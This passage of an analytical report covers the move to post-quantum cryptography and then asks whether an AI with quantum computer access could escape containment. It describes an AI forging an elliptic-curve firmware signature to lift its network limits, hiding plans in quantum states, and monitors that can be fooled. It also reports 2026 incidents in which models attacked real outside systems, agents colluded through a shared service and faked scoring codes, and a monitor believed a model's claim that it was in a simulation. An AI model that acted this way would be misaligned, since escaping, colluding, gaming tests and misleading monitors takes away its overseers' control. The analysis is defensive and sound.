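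AES would still protect stored weights, since there is no sign of a problem with it in the public statements. RSA might also remain secure until a quantum computer able to break it is built. In that respect, a weakness confined to 256-bit curves would be less damaging than such a computer, which would also break RSA and larger curves.

If Valsorda is wrong, the companies may have found a weakness in some less common method, or one that only a quantum computer could exploit. In either case, quantum hardware would probably remain the first threat to 256-bit curves, and the hardware estimates would still be the best guide to when that threat will arrive. If the weakness instead extends to RSA, as Prince's advice might imply, ordinary computers could eventually threaten nearly all the older public-key cryptography that AI developers use.

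Even if the most reassuring of these possibilities is true, attacks on cryptography may not have to wait for quantum hardware. An AI model running for 60 hours halved HAWK's effective key length without a quantum computer, and the government has confirmed that AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. A threat model that estimates when elliptic-curve cryptography will be broken only from progress in quantum hardware now leaves out attacks found by AI, which could plausibly come sooner.

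## Post-quantum cryptography and the move to it

Developers have to replace elliptic-curve cryptography and RSA with post-quantum methods, whether a quantum computer or an AI-discovered attack breaks elliptic curves first. Much of the web already uses post-quantum key exchange. The move to post-quantum signatures has barely begun, and keys built into hardware will take longest to replace.

### The standards and the problems behind them

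NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. In March 2025 it chose a further method, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM.

| Method | Purpose | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Agreeing on keys | Solve linear equations that contain small errors |
| ML-DSA | Signatures | Solve similar equations to find the key, or a related lattice problem to forge a signature |
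| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Run a hash function backwards |
| HQC | Agreeing on keys | Correct the errors in what looks like a random code |

SLH-DSA uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse. To sign a single bit, Alice can pick two long random numbers, keep them secret and publish their fingerprints. Later she reveals the first number to sign a 0, or the second to sign a 1, and anyone can check the number against its fingerprint. A forger would need to search blindly for a number with a given fingerprint, and a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would only reduce the number of guesses to roughly its square root.

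Each pair of numbers works only once, so SLH-DSA arranges a vast number of similar keys in trees under one public key. It relies on fewer unproven assumptions than the other methods, but its smallest signature is 7,856 bytes, more than 120 times the size of a P-256 signature.

HQC uses error-correcting codes, which also let phones recover garbled signals. The sender encodes a message and deliberately adds errors, which the recipient can easily correct with a private key. To everyone else, the code has no apparent structure, and nobody knows an efficient way to correct errors in such a code.

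### Learning with errors

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose Alice has two secret numbers, x = 4 and y = 7, and does all her arithmetic with remainders after division by 23. She could publish these equations:

- 3x + 5y = 1
- 8x + 2y = 0
- 6x + 11y = 9

Anyone could solve the first two equations and find her secret. So Alice adds a small error to each answer before publishing. Here the errors are +1, −1 and 0, which change the answers to 2, 22 and 9. (With remainders, one less than 0 is 22.) An eavesdropper who solves the first two equations as if they were exact now gets x = 18 and y = 8. In the third equation, those values give 12 instead of 9, so the eavesdropper can tell that something is wrong but not which equations contain errors.

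With two unknowns, the eavesdropper can still try all 529 possible pairs. Only the pair 4 and 7 comes within 1 of the published answer in every equation. The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns and more than 10⁴³⁰ possible secrets, so trying them all is infeasible. The method taught in schools, eliminating one unknown at a time, also fails because it requires multiplying equations, which multiplies their errors. Multiplying an equation by 8 turns an error of 1 into an error of 8, and after a few more steps the errors cover the whole range from 0 to 22.

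Alice can still use the equations to receive a secret bit from Bob. Bob adds up a random selection of them, say the first and third, and gets 9x + 16y = 11. To send a 1, he adds 11 to the right-hand side, which is about half of 23. To send a 0, he adds nothing. He then sends Alice the 9, the 16 and the total, which is 22 if the bit is 1. Alice knows x and y, so she calculates that 9x + 16y should be 10. She subtracts this from 22 and gets 12, which is close to 11, so the bit is 1. If Bob had sent a 0, she would have got 1, which is close to 0.

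With only three equations, an eavesdropper could guess which ones Bob added. ML-KEM prevents this by having the sender add fresh errors, and it uses far more unknowns.

This is the nearest-grid-point problem from the previous section in another form. The answers without errors are points on the grid, and the errors move Alice's published answers slightly off it.

Shor's algorithm finds the period of a pattern that repeats exactly. In factoring and discrete logarithms, knowing the period makes the secret easy to compute. Nobody has found a calculation on noisy equations that repeats in a way that reveals x and y.

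### Two quantum attacks that collapsed

Nobody has proved that learning with errors is hard, either. Since a proposed secret is easy to check, a proof that no efficient method can find it would also settle P versus NP. For many public-key schemes, cryptographers can prove the weaker result that an efficient attack would also efficiently solve some well-defined mathematical problem, as security engineer Ryan Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. How hard that problem is remains an open question. Confidence that it is hard comes from failed attacks, so it depends on who has tried and how much effort they made.

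Two recent attacks looked for a few days as if they might succeed. In April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that would have solved some forms of learning with errors in polynomial time. In *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, Schneier (2024) urged caution but was not surprised, because he thought researchers had not analysed lattices nearly enough. On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step. Chen did not know how to fix it and withdrew the claim.

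The second attack came from Daniel Simon, whose quantum algorithm from the early 1990s had led Shor to develop his. In early August 2026, Simon, who now works at Amazon Web Services, posted a draft that claimed a polynomial-time quantum solution to the dihedral coset problem. Oded Regev had shown in 2004 that an efficient quantum solution to this problem would also solve certain lattice problems.

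In the dihedral coset problem, a quantum computer receives many states, each a superposition of two numbers that differ by a secret amount, s. The starting number is different each time. A similar situation arises after the third step of Shor's algorithm, where the Fourier transform removes the starting number. The transform removes it here too, but leaves only a random label and one qubit, whose clock hand has turned by an amount that depends on the label and s. Measuring that qubit reveals very little about s. Many such qubits must be combined, which is hard to do efficiently. The best established method takes a number of steps whose exponent grows with the square root of the length of s.

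Simon proposed a way to combine them in groups. Specialists checked the proof on a public Discord server and within days found serious problems in two of its main steps. One of them, Daniel Apon, then published a counterexample to one step, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

By 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm itself cannot work, so a better proof would not help. In effect, the algorithm keeps only about the top third of each label and discards the rest. They showed that what remains contains almost no information about the last bit of s. If s is 300 bits long, the advantage over guessing is about one part in 10³⁰, ignoring smaller factors. They also released Lean code so that others could check the result by machine. Simon responded with a note and a revised paper in October,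 but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn the refutation.

Even if the draft's algorithm had been correct, it would have been far from practical, because it needed at least n¹³ quantum states, or 10²⁶ when n is 100, plus the computation to process them.

These failures are modest evidence that lattices are secure, since capable people tried to break them and could not. But the refutation covers only algorithms that discard information as Simon's did, so another approach to the same problem might succeed. Three months later, Anthropic's quantum algorithm made real but impractical progress against structured lattices.

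The two lines of attack also threaten different kinds of lattice scheme. Anthropic's algorithm exploits the extra regularity of structured lattices, so an unstructured scheme such as FrodoKEM avoids it. Simon's would have applied most directly to unstructured lattices. A developer who wants protection against both needs a method that does not use lattices, such as HQC or SLH-DSA.

ML-KEM might fail one day, but that is no reason to keep RSA or elliptic curves, because a known attack can break both once the quantum hardware exists.

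### Hybrids and replaceable algorithms

A hybrid key exchange runs an old method and a new one together. The most widely available version combines X25519, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, with the newer ML-KEM. The browser and the website agree on one secret with each method, then mix both secrets to make the key for the conversation. An attacker who learns only one of the secrets cannot calculate the key.

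If someone broke ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, the elliptic curve X25519 would still protect the connection. It adds only 32 bytes to messages of more than a kilobyte.

However, this hybrid is only as strong as ML-KEM against a quantum computer. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, the same may eventually be true against ordinary computers. CIRG encourages hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations. A hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC, for example, would still resist a quantum computer if one of them failed, though its messages would be larger.

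Hybrid signatures work only if the computer checking them requires both component signatures to be valid. If it accepts either one, an attacker only needs to forge the weaker one. OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers, now offers keys that combine ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve scheme, and Valsorda recommends switching to them.

The main objection to hybrids is that engineers have to maintain and test two methods and eventually remove the old one. The NSA's earlier guidance preferred post-quantum methods alone, but its December advisory allows hybrid key exchange. Valsorda reads this as a sign of hurry, since most software already supports the hybrid. The change is sensible, because protecting traffic now is worth a second migration in a few years.

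Years without a serious attack do not guarantee that a method is safe. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that used neither lattices nor codes. Their attack took about an hour on a single ordinary processor core. Researchers had been studying SIKE's basic idea for 11 years. CIRG therefore wants NIST to standardise more methods with different designs, even if they are less efficient.

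Alternatives are useful only if engineers can switch to them quickly, an ability called crypto-agility. A program that calls a shared encryption library can often get a new method through an update. But a device that has set aside 64 bytes for a signature cannot accept one of 2,420 bytes, even with better software. The NSA advises buyers to ask for enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. Systems also have to stop accepting a method once it fails, or an attacker may be able to trick two computers into using it.

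### Deadlines and pledges

Governments and companies have set these dates:

- From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. This rule comes from CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved methods, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. For general use, the list allows only the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.
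- In the first half of 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their own systems, with critical ones done earlier. They had previously expected this to take several more years.
- In 2029, Google aims to complete its own switch.
- By 2030, US agencies must use post-quantum key exchange on their most important systems, and by 2031 post-quantum signatures. They have until 2035 for everything else, under an executive order from June 2026 that Matishak and Martin describe.
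- By 1 January 2031, British organisations with high-value data, critical systems or complex dependencies should finish their most important migration work.
- After 2030, NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every key size it currently approves, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. Deprecated methods are still permitted, but anyone using them accepts a risk. After 2035, NIST will disallow them, as EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports.

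NIST may replace the dates it published on 27 October 2026. On 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and it said it would soon issue a faster timetable, according to Soghoian.

The pledge by Anthropic and OpenAI is much more ambitious than the government deadlines for existing systems. But the companies do not say which systems they consider critical, or whether the pledge covers their suppliers' software and the chips in data centres they rent.

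The NSA's December advisory sets out six steps, which gHale (2026) lists in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*:

1. Find out where the organisation uses cryptography.
2. Move web-style connections to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects them, with approved settings.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities, the organisations or internal services that sign certificates.
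4. Replace certificates and the keys that sign software.
5. Update software and firmware to support the new methods.
6. Decide what to do about equipment that cannot change, and monitor it for weak cryptography.

Some of these steps have to happen in order. An organisation cannot issue post-quantum certificates in step 4 until the authorities from step 3 exist. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, estimates that the whole list will take months to years. It interprets the NSA's "immediate" as an instruction to start immediately, since trying to finish immediately would cause outages.

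A limited supply of certified products also constrains US agencies. R Street reports that only 16 post-quantum implementations had the required federal certification as of September.

The move to post-quantum cryptography involves a tension between speed and care. On 1 December, Keegan Ryan (2026) warned in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that a mistake made while hurriedly changing keys was a greater risk than the new lattice algorithm. That advice was for people who already use post-quantum methods, and it came a day before the government disclosed weaknesses in other cryptography. For a developer still using only elliptic curves, delay is now harder to justify. Replacing the key exchange first offers a large benefit with comparatively little disruption.

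### Why key exchange moves faster than signatures

In late October 2025, Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic reaching its network used post-quantum key exchange. The share is probably higher now. According to Ryan, ML-KEM works in most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, and in Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH.

Certificates are far behind in the move to post-quantum cryptography. Shachar Hirshberg, chief executive of the security firm Artemis, told gHale that 95 percent of the certificates the firm sees across its customers use RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum. One firm's customers may not be typical, but Ryan also finds that ML-DSA is much less common in practice than ML-KEM.

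Key exchange is easier to replace because it involves only the two computers in a connection, which make new keys each time and discard them afterwards. They can already use ML-KEM if both support it, and otherwise they can fall back to the old method. A browser company can add support for hundreds of millions of people in one update, and each website that then adds support protects its visitors immediately.

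A certificate involves more parties. Before a website can rely on a post-quantum certificate, an authority has to issue it, and visitors' browsers have to support it and trust the authority's key. These trusted keys, called roots, are stored in browsers, operating systems and devices, some of which rarely receive updates.

Adding a new root also gives no protection while browsers still trust the old one. Suppose a browser trusts ten roots and its maker replaces nine of them with post-quantum versions. An attacker who can forge signatures under the tenth can still impersonate any website to that browser. Hurst makes the same point about clients that already trust a new root. Most of the benefit of replacing signatures therefore comes at the end of the migration, whereas upgrading key exchange gives some protection to each upgraded connection.

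The size of post-quantum signatures and keys is a smaller obstacle. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, against 384 for RSA-3072, according to slides by NIST's Andrew Regenscheid (2026). Sending three signatures and two public keys over a connection takes nearly 10 kilobytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA, but only about a third of a kilobyte with P-256. Laptops can easily handle the extra data, but it slows connections on poor networks and can overwhelm small devices.

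Replacing signatures also seemed less urgent because, unlike recorded traffic, they are safe until an attack exists. If AI has found a practical way to forge elliptic-curve signatures, that reason for waiting no longer holds.

Hurst gives a discouraging precedent. US agencies had a deadline of December 2009 to add signatures to the system that translates web addresses into network addresses. They had guidance, a pilot project and a deadline for submitting their plans. Nearly 17 years later, NIST can still find federal domains without the signatures.

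### What this means for AI data centres

An AI developer controls both ends of many of its most sensitive connections, such as those that carry weights between its data centres. It can move these to hybrid key exchange without waiting for browser makers or the public. Internal certificates are also easier to migrate than public ones, because the developer can run its own certificate authority and decide which roots its servers trust. Completing this work in the first half of 2027 would be difficult but plausible for a company with good engineers and strong motivation.

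Hardware is much harder to move to post-quantum cryptography, because some manufacturers build firmware keys permanently into chips. As well as the main processor, a server's graphics chips, network cards and the small controllers used to manage it remotely can have their own firmware checks. The developer may have to replace any part whose check it cannot update.

Suppose a developer replaces a fifth of its servers each year and starts buying ones with post-quantum firmware checks in January 2028. It will retire the last of its old servers at the end of 2032, more than five years after the date in the Anthropic and OpenAI pledge. Replacing working equipment sooner would be very expensive, and chip shortages could delay replacement further.

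Purchasing decisions are therefore important. Hurst suggests asking suppliers to show how a customer would change the algorithm that checks a device's firmware. The change might require replacing the circuit board, and a buyer should know that before signing the contract. A developer that rents its computing power should ask its cloud provider the same question.

The developer can partly protect equipment that it cannot replace. It could require a separate ML-DSA signature on every firmware update and have a management server check that signature before passing the update on. An attacker could then not get an update through the server with a forged elliptic-curve signature alone. But an attacker who could reach the device directly would bypass the server, so the developer would also have to restrict network access to the device.

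### What migration does not repair

New cryptography requires new software, which can have flaws. In 2023, researchers found that the running time of several implementations of Kyber, the method that became ML-KEM, varied slightly with secret data. They showed that an attacker could recover a private key by measuring those times. The mathematics was sound, and programmers fixed the problem by changing the code.

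Valsorda wants the transition to come before all other work on cryptography, but he says bugs that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine may matter more. A security team that stopped fixing such bugs to work on ML-KEM could end up less secure.

Post-quantum signatures do not stop someone from using a stolen credential either. A thief who has an employee's login device, or who persuades the help desk to register a new one, can produce valid ML-DSA signatures that the server will accept.

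Migration also cannot protect recordings or encrypted files that an attacker already has. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, suggested to gHale that companies list the algorithms they have used in the past and use now, then re-examine old breaches in which someone took encrypted data. A company may have closed such a case because the thief could not read the files, but the thief may be able to read them later.

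## Whether an AI with access to a quantum computer could escape containment

The escape claim concerns an AI system that is already inside a developer's systems and uses a quantum computer to get out. It needs four premises:

1. The AI system can use a codebreaking quantum computer.
2. The barrier around it depends on cryptography that such a machine can break.
3. The AI system can get the data the attack needs, such as the right public key, and can deliver whatever it forges.
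4. It has no easier way out, so the quantum computer makes the difference.

No quantum computer capable of codebreaking exists yet, so nobody can carry out the attack today. Even once one exists, the claim will rest on the assumption that an AI has no easier way out. That assumption is weak, because AI models left their test environments several times in 2026 without quantum hardware.

### Getting time on a quantum computer

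Few organisations own a quantum computer. The University of Michigan (2026) lists IBM, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, D-Wave, IonQ and Quantinuum as the major companies in the field. The machines are so expensive and complex that most users pay for access through the cloud.

An AI system would almost certainly have to use a quantum computer through the cloud too. A system on an isolated machine cannot send jobs to a remote quantum computer, and a system that can reach one over the open internet has already largely escaped containment. The escape claim therefore applies mainly when the developer has connected the AI system to a quantum computer and almost nothing else, for instance to calculate the energies of new battery materials.

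Operators also control who gets an account. *NSCC Quantum User Account Management Policy* (Wong, 2026) sets out Singapore's rules for researchers who use Quantinuum's machines. Applicants need an approved project and an email address from their organisation, and administrators check their identity and screen them against a US government list. The administrators log every login and job, watch for unusual behaviour and audit accounts every six months. Users may not run code that could serve, even in part, "for compromising any encryption".

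Such rules would make it hard for an AI system to open an account under a false name, but would do less to stop one that already has a researcher's permission to use an account. The ban on codebreaking also depends on someone noticing the codebreaking program. IBM's cloud service records when a user runs, reads, cancels or deletes a job, but not what the job was for. An operator could inspect the program itself, though cryptographers have designed "blind" protocols that hide a calculation from the machine running it. *Quantum cryptography with classical communication* (2022) discusses these protocols. The operator would still see how many qubits the job used and for how long.

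Under today's limits, a long attack would be easy to notice. IBM's service cancels any job after three hours, according to its *Maximum execution time for Qiskit Runtime workloads*. The computing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (OLCF) counts quantum time in minutes over a rolling 28-day window, and a committee reviews requests for more, according to its user guide, *IBM Quantum*. The atom-based design that breaks a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in 10 days would need 14,400 minutes.

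Operators will probably relax these limits once their machines can run useful calculations for days, and a long chemistry job might then look much like an attack. Google's faster design would need only 18 minutes per key, which is within IBM's current limit, but it would use nearly half a million physical qubits. At first, that would probably be most of one of the world's largest quantum computers, and its operator would have good reason to know what each customer was running.

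Export controls do little to restrict remote access to quantum computers. In 2024 the United States began to require export licences for key quantum computing components (Zhang, 2024, *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers*). The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* describes similar controls in allied countries, ranging from cooling equipment to technical know-how. These controls make it harder to acquire a machine, but IonQ (2025) says that providing cloud services is "not an export-controlled activity".

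### Which containment measures depend on cryptography

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. They include least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs), traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. Cryptography matters most for traceable identity, which often relies on digital signatures. Interruptibility can be as simple as a switch that cuts the power.

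| Measure | What it depends on | Could a codebreaking machine defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for staff and programs | Digital signatures | Yes, if they use RSA or elliptic curves |
| Signed commands and updates | Digital signatures | Yes, if they use RSA or elliptic curves |
| Encrypted links between other machines | Key exchange, then AES | Yes, if the key exchange is an old one and the AI system can record the traffic |
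| No network connection | Physical separation | No |
| One-way data links | Physical design | No |
| Sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs | Software without exploitable flaws | No |
| Limited permissions | Correct settings | Only by impersonating someone with more permissions |
| Human approval | A person's judgement | Only if the approval arrives as a signature that the AI system can forge |
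| Monitoring | Someone noticing and reacting in time | Not directly |

Some designs rely on cryptography for containment. Suppose an AI agent runs in a sandbox and can contact one internal service, which controls the network settings. The service carries out any request that includes an administrator's token, signed with an elliptic-curve key. If the agent had a quantum computer able to break elliptic-curve cryptography, it could calculate the private key from the public one, sign its own token and request an open connection.

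The developer could prevent this by switching the tokens to ML-DSA. It could also block the agent from contacting the service, or require a person to change network settings at a separate terminal. The last two fixes would also work against a stolen token.

An AI system can use forged signatures to issue commands that look genuine, but the forgeries do not block genuine commands. A person can still order a shutdown unless the system has already used forged credentials to lock that person out.

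The agent also needs the right data. The public keys for tokens are usually easier to get than those behind staff logins, as they are for an outside attacker. To read an encrypted link between two other machines, the agent first has to copy the traffic. A program in a sandbox should see only its own connections, so if the agent can intercept other machines' traffic, some other part of the containment has already failed.

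### How AI models got out of their test environments in 2026

Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Each was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier.

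Claude Mythos 5 then uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

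Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Other layers of defence were weak too. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, catch such behaviour reliably.

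Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

OpenAI says that its agents got out of their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the cybersecurity test in July in which this happened. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many of those that later misbehaved had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for ways to cheat. They noticed one another through the same service, which did not keep its users' activity separate, and about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more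 than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

These agents did get around one piece of cryptography. The test required them to retrieve codes that OpenAI's test software produced with a keyed function, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the codes themselves. They found out how the test used the function, which relied on a default setting, and did not break the function itself. Shor's algorithm does not apply to such functions, so a quantum computer would have been little help.

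METR's account is incomplete. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also did not check OpenAI's report, so the description of the software flaw comes only from the company.

In the published accounts, containment failed because of a wrong network setting, poor separation between users of a shared service, and a flaw in that service's software. None of these failures involved a quantum computer or required a model to break public-key cryptography.

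An AI system trying to escape will probably take the easiest route, so these incidents do not prove that quantum codebreaking would never matter. It would matter more if developers closed the easier routes. But a system that can find unknown software flaws has much less need for a quantum computer, and future models will probably be better at finding them.

A system might also persuade a person to let it out. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a role-playing experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a superintelligent AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. The gatekeeper often gave in. This game between people is weak evidence about real AI systems, but better cryptography would not have changed the outcome.

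### A far more capable AI with a cheap quantum computer

The escape claim is strongest if AI systems become far more capable and quantum computers become cheap before developers replace their old signature schemes. Suppose a developer has fixed the exploitable flaws in its sandbox, checked all its settings and trained its staff to resist persuasion. Its AI system designs new materials and can send jobs to a quantum computer in the same building. The server it runs on has a controller that accepts firmware updates signed with an elliptic-curve key, and the manufacturer permanently built the matching public key into the chip.

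The AI system disguises an attack as a chemistry job and recovers the manufacturer's private key in 18 minutes. It then signs an update that removes the limits on its network access. All four premises hold here, and the escape depends on the quantum computer. The job might go unnoticed, because an operator with many cheap machines could be running thousands of jobs a day. Any other containment layers that used elliptic-curve signatures would fail at the same time.

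Even then, the system would have to deliver the update to the controller, and physical separation could prevent that. The update also couldn't create a network connection where there was no cable or radio. The scenario is also somewhat implausible, because it requires a developer who closes every easier route but still uses elliptic curves after cheap codebreaking machines exist. That would most plausibly happen with old hardware whose keys can't be changed.

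Greater AI capability also makes the quantum computer less important. AI models using ordinary computers have already found weaknesses in cryptography, and a far more capable model might find an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography or on the methods that replace it. Shor's algorithm is public, so a quantum computer would make the most difference to a system that could follow published instructions but could not find new flaws in software, which the most capable models can already do.

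Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, consider an even more powerful opponent. In a scenario based on their research at RAND, Alice and Bob exchange messages while an AI tries to intercept them. The AI's assumed abilities grow from finding stored keys to discovering new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment, adopting post-quantum methods and finally using a one-time pad.

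A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message and used only once. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the digit 4 and the key is 9. She adds them to get 13, keeps the last digit and sends 3. An AI that sees the 3 learns nothing about the message, because each of the ten possible digits fits exactly one of the ten equally likely keys. No quantum computer or mathematical discovery can change this. But Alice and Bob need a secure way to share a new key for every message, and an AI that steals the key can read the message.

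Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not expect perfect containment. They hypothesise that layers of defence could delay an AI and increase the chance of detecting it, and they suggest requiring several people to approve important actions so that persuading one person is not enough. Their argument is more convincing for secrecy than for containment. A one-time pad can keep an AI from reading other people's messages, but a useful AI has to send people messages of its own, and some of those messages could be manipulative.

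### Whether quantum computation would be harder to oversee

The other way an AI system might escape, according to the claim, is by becoming too hard to monitor. Overseers of ordinary AI systems can copy everything. When Anthropic investigated its incidents, researchers restarted models from chosen points, changed the evidence they were given and examined their internal activity. Researchers could not do the same halfway through a quantum calculation, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and measuring it disturbs it.

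Sevilla and Moreno (2019) conclude in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research* that an overseer could efficiently read only the inputs and outputs of a quantum calculation. Reconstructing the state in between would require a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

Overseers can't read the intermediate states of a quantum computation, which would be a serious problem if an AI system did most of its thinking on a quantum computer. But quantum hardware is badly suited to running large neural networks, so a future system is more likely to run on ordinary chips and use a quantum computer for particular calculations. Overseers could still examine the system's reasoning, the quantum program it submitted and the answer it received. They would also know the steps that produced the intermediate states.

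An AI system might still try to hide something in those states. Sevilla and Moreno point out that it could also hide its plans with ordinary encryption, although that would look suspicious if its task didn't require it. Unreadable quantum states would look less suspicious, because they are a normal part of a quantum calculation.

One proposed safeguard is a quantum tripwire, an extra qubit that changes if any part of the superposition reaches a forbidden condition. If measuring the qubit had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the change, an overseer would need about a million ordinary runs to notice it. Amplitude estimation, a technique related to Grover's algorithm, would reduce this to roughly a thousand repetitions of the calculation. The overseer would still have to know which condition to forbid, which may be the hardest part.

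Outputs are easier to check. If a quantum computer returns the factors of a number, anyone can check them by multiplying. Some other answers have no such simple test, and for years nobody knew whether an ordinary computer could check them. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) proved that an ordinary computer can check the answer to any yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can answer efficiently, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

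The verifier, an ordinary computer, first translates the question into a description of a physical system. If the answer is yes, the system has a low-energy state, which the quantum computer has to prepare. Estimating the energy takes only two kinds of measurement on each qubit, a standard one and one that applies a Hadamard gate first. The verifier has no quantum equipment, so it needs a way to stop the quantum computer from reporting false results.

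Mahadev's method uses a function in which every output comes from exactly two inputs. Anyone can calculate the function, but finding both inputs for the same output requires a secret called a trapdoor. For one qubit, the exchange works roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends the function and keeps the trapdoor. Suppose the inputs 010 and 101 both give the output 6.
2. The quantum computer links the 0 part of its qubit to 010 and the 1 part to 101. It reports the 6, which commits it to that state.
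3. The verifier chooses at random to run either a test or a measurement.
4. In a test, the quantum computer has to return an input that gives 6. In a measurement, it returns a result that is scrambled in a way that depends on both inputs, so only the verifier can unscramble it.

The quantum computer does not have both inputs, so it cannot choose a false result that will unscramble to a particular answer. For the standard measurement, the verifier instead sends a function in which each output has only one input, so the verifier can determine from the output whether the qubit is 0 or 1. The quantum computer cannot distinguish the two kinds of function, so it can't adjust its behaviour to the one it receives.

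Mahadev's protocol takes four messages and relies on quantum computers being unable to solve learning with errors, according to *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026). Anthropic's November algorithm targets structured versions of that problem, so it doesn't directly threaten the protocol. But an AI with an efficient quantum attack on ordinary learning with errors might be able to fool the verifier.

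The protocol also adds a lot of computation, because the quantum computer has to calculate a cryptographic function in superposition for every qubit it commits. More fundamentally, the protocol checks only whether an answer is correct. A quantum computer that correctly calculated one bit of someone's private key would pass, so overseers would still need to review what the AI system was using the machine for.

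### Proposals to use quantum effects as a barrier

Sevilla and Moreno argue that a quantum computer would not be a natural box for an AI, even though it works only while it is well isolated from its surroundings. An AI running on one could send a message by letting part of its quantum state collapse, which also happens whenever a quantum computer gives an answer. Overseers could not reliably detect the message by checking for a collapse, because the check would cause one.

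The Futurium post suggests "control via decoherence", a kill switch that would force a quantum processor into an ordinary state. Such a switch should be easy to build, since the difficult part of quantum engineering is preventing decoherence. But it would affect only what runs on the quantum processor, so an AI running on ordinary chips would lose a tool and keep running. Cutting the power to the quantum computer would have the same effect.

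The post also proposes "self-policing" circuits that would be physically unable to carry out prohibited operations. But codebreaking and chemistry use the same basic gates. An operator could instead offer a machine with only a few hundred logical qubits, too few for the known attacks on 256-bit elliptic curves. This would prevent such attacks until someone found one that needed fewer qubits, but it would also rule out some useful chemistry.

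A more ambitious idea circulating online is to build quantum states into the AI's own hardware, so that any attempt to escape would disrupt its reasoning. The idea appeals partly because it might avoid the theoretical argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that total containment is impossible.

That argument starts with any program, T, and adds an instruction to do something harmful if T ever finishes. A perfect harm detector would then reveal whether T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so a perfect harm detector cannot exist. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. A developer does not need a detector that works on every program to keep one particular system off the internet.

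The theorem would still apply to quantum hardware. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, argue that quantum computers cannot solve problems that ordinary computers could not solve even with unlimited time, such as Turing's problem. The proposed barrier assumes that the AI reasons with quantum states. Today's AI systems run on ordinary chips, so they have no such states for the barrier to disrupt.

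Sevilla and Moreno's more practical suggestion is to give the quantum computer to the overseers. They could use it to generate patterns that an ordinary computer cannot efficiently reproduce, and build these into the AI system's training rewards to make the rewards harder to manipulate. This assumes the AI system has no access to a quantum computer, whereas the escape claim assumes it does.
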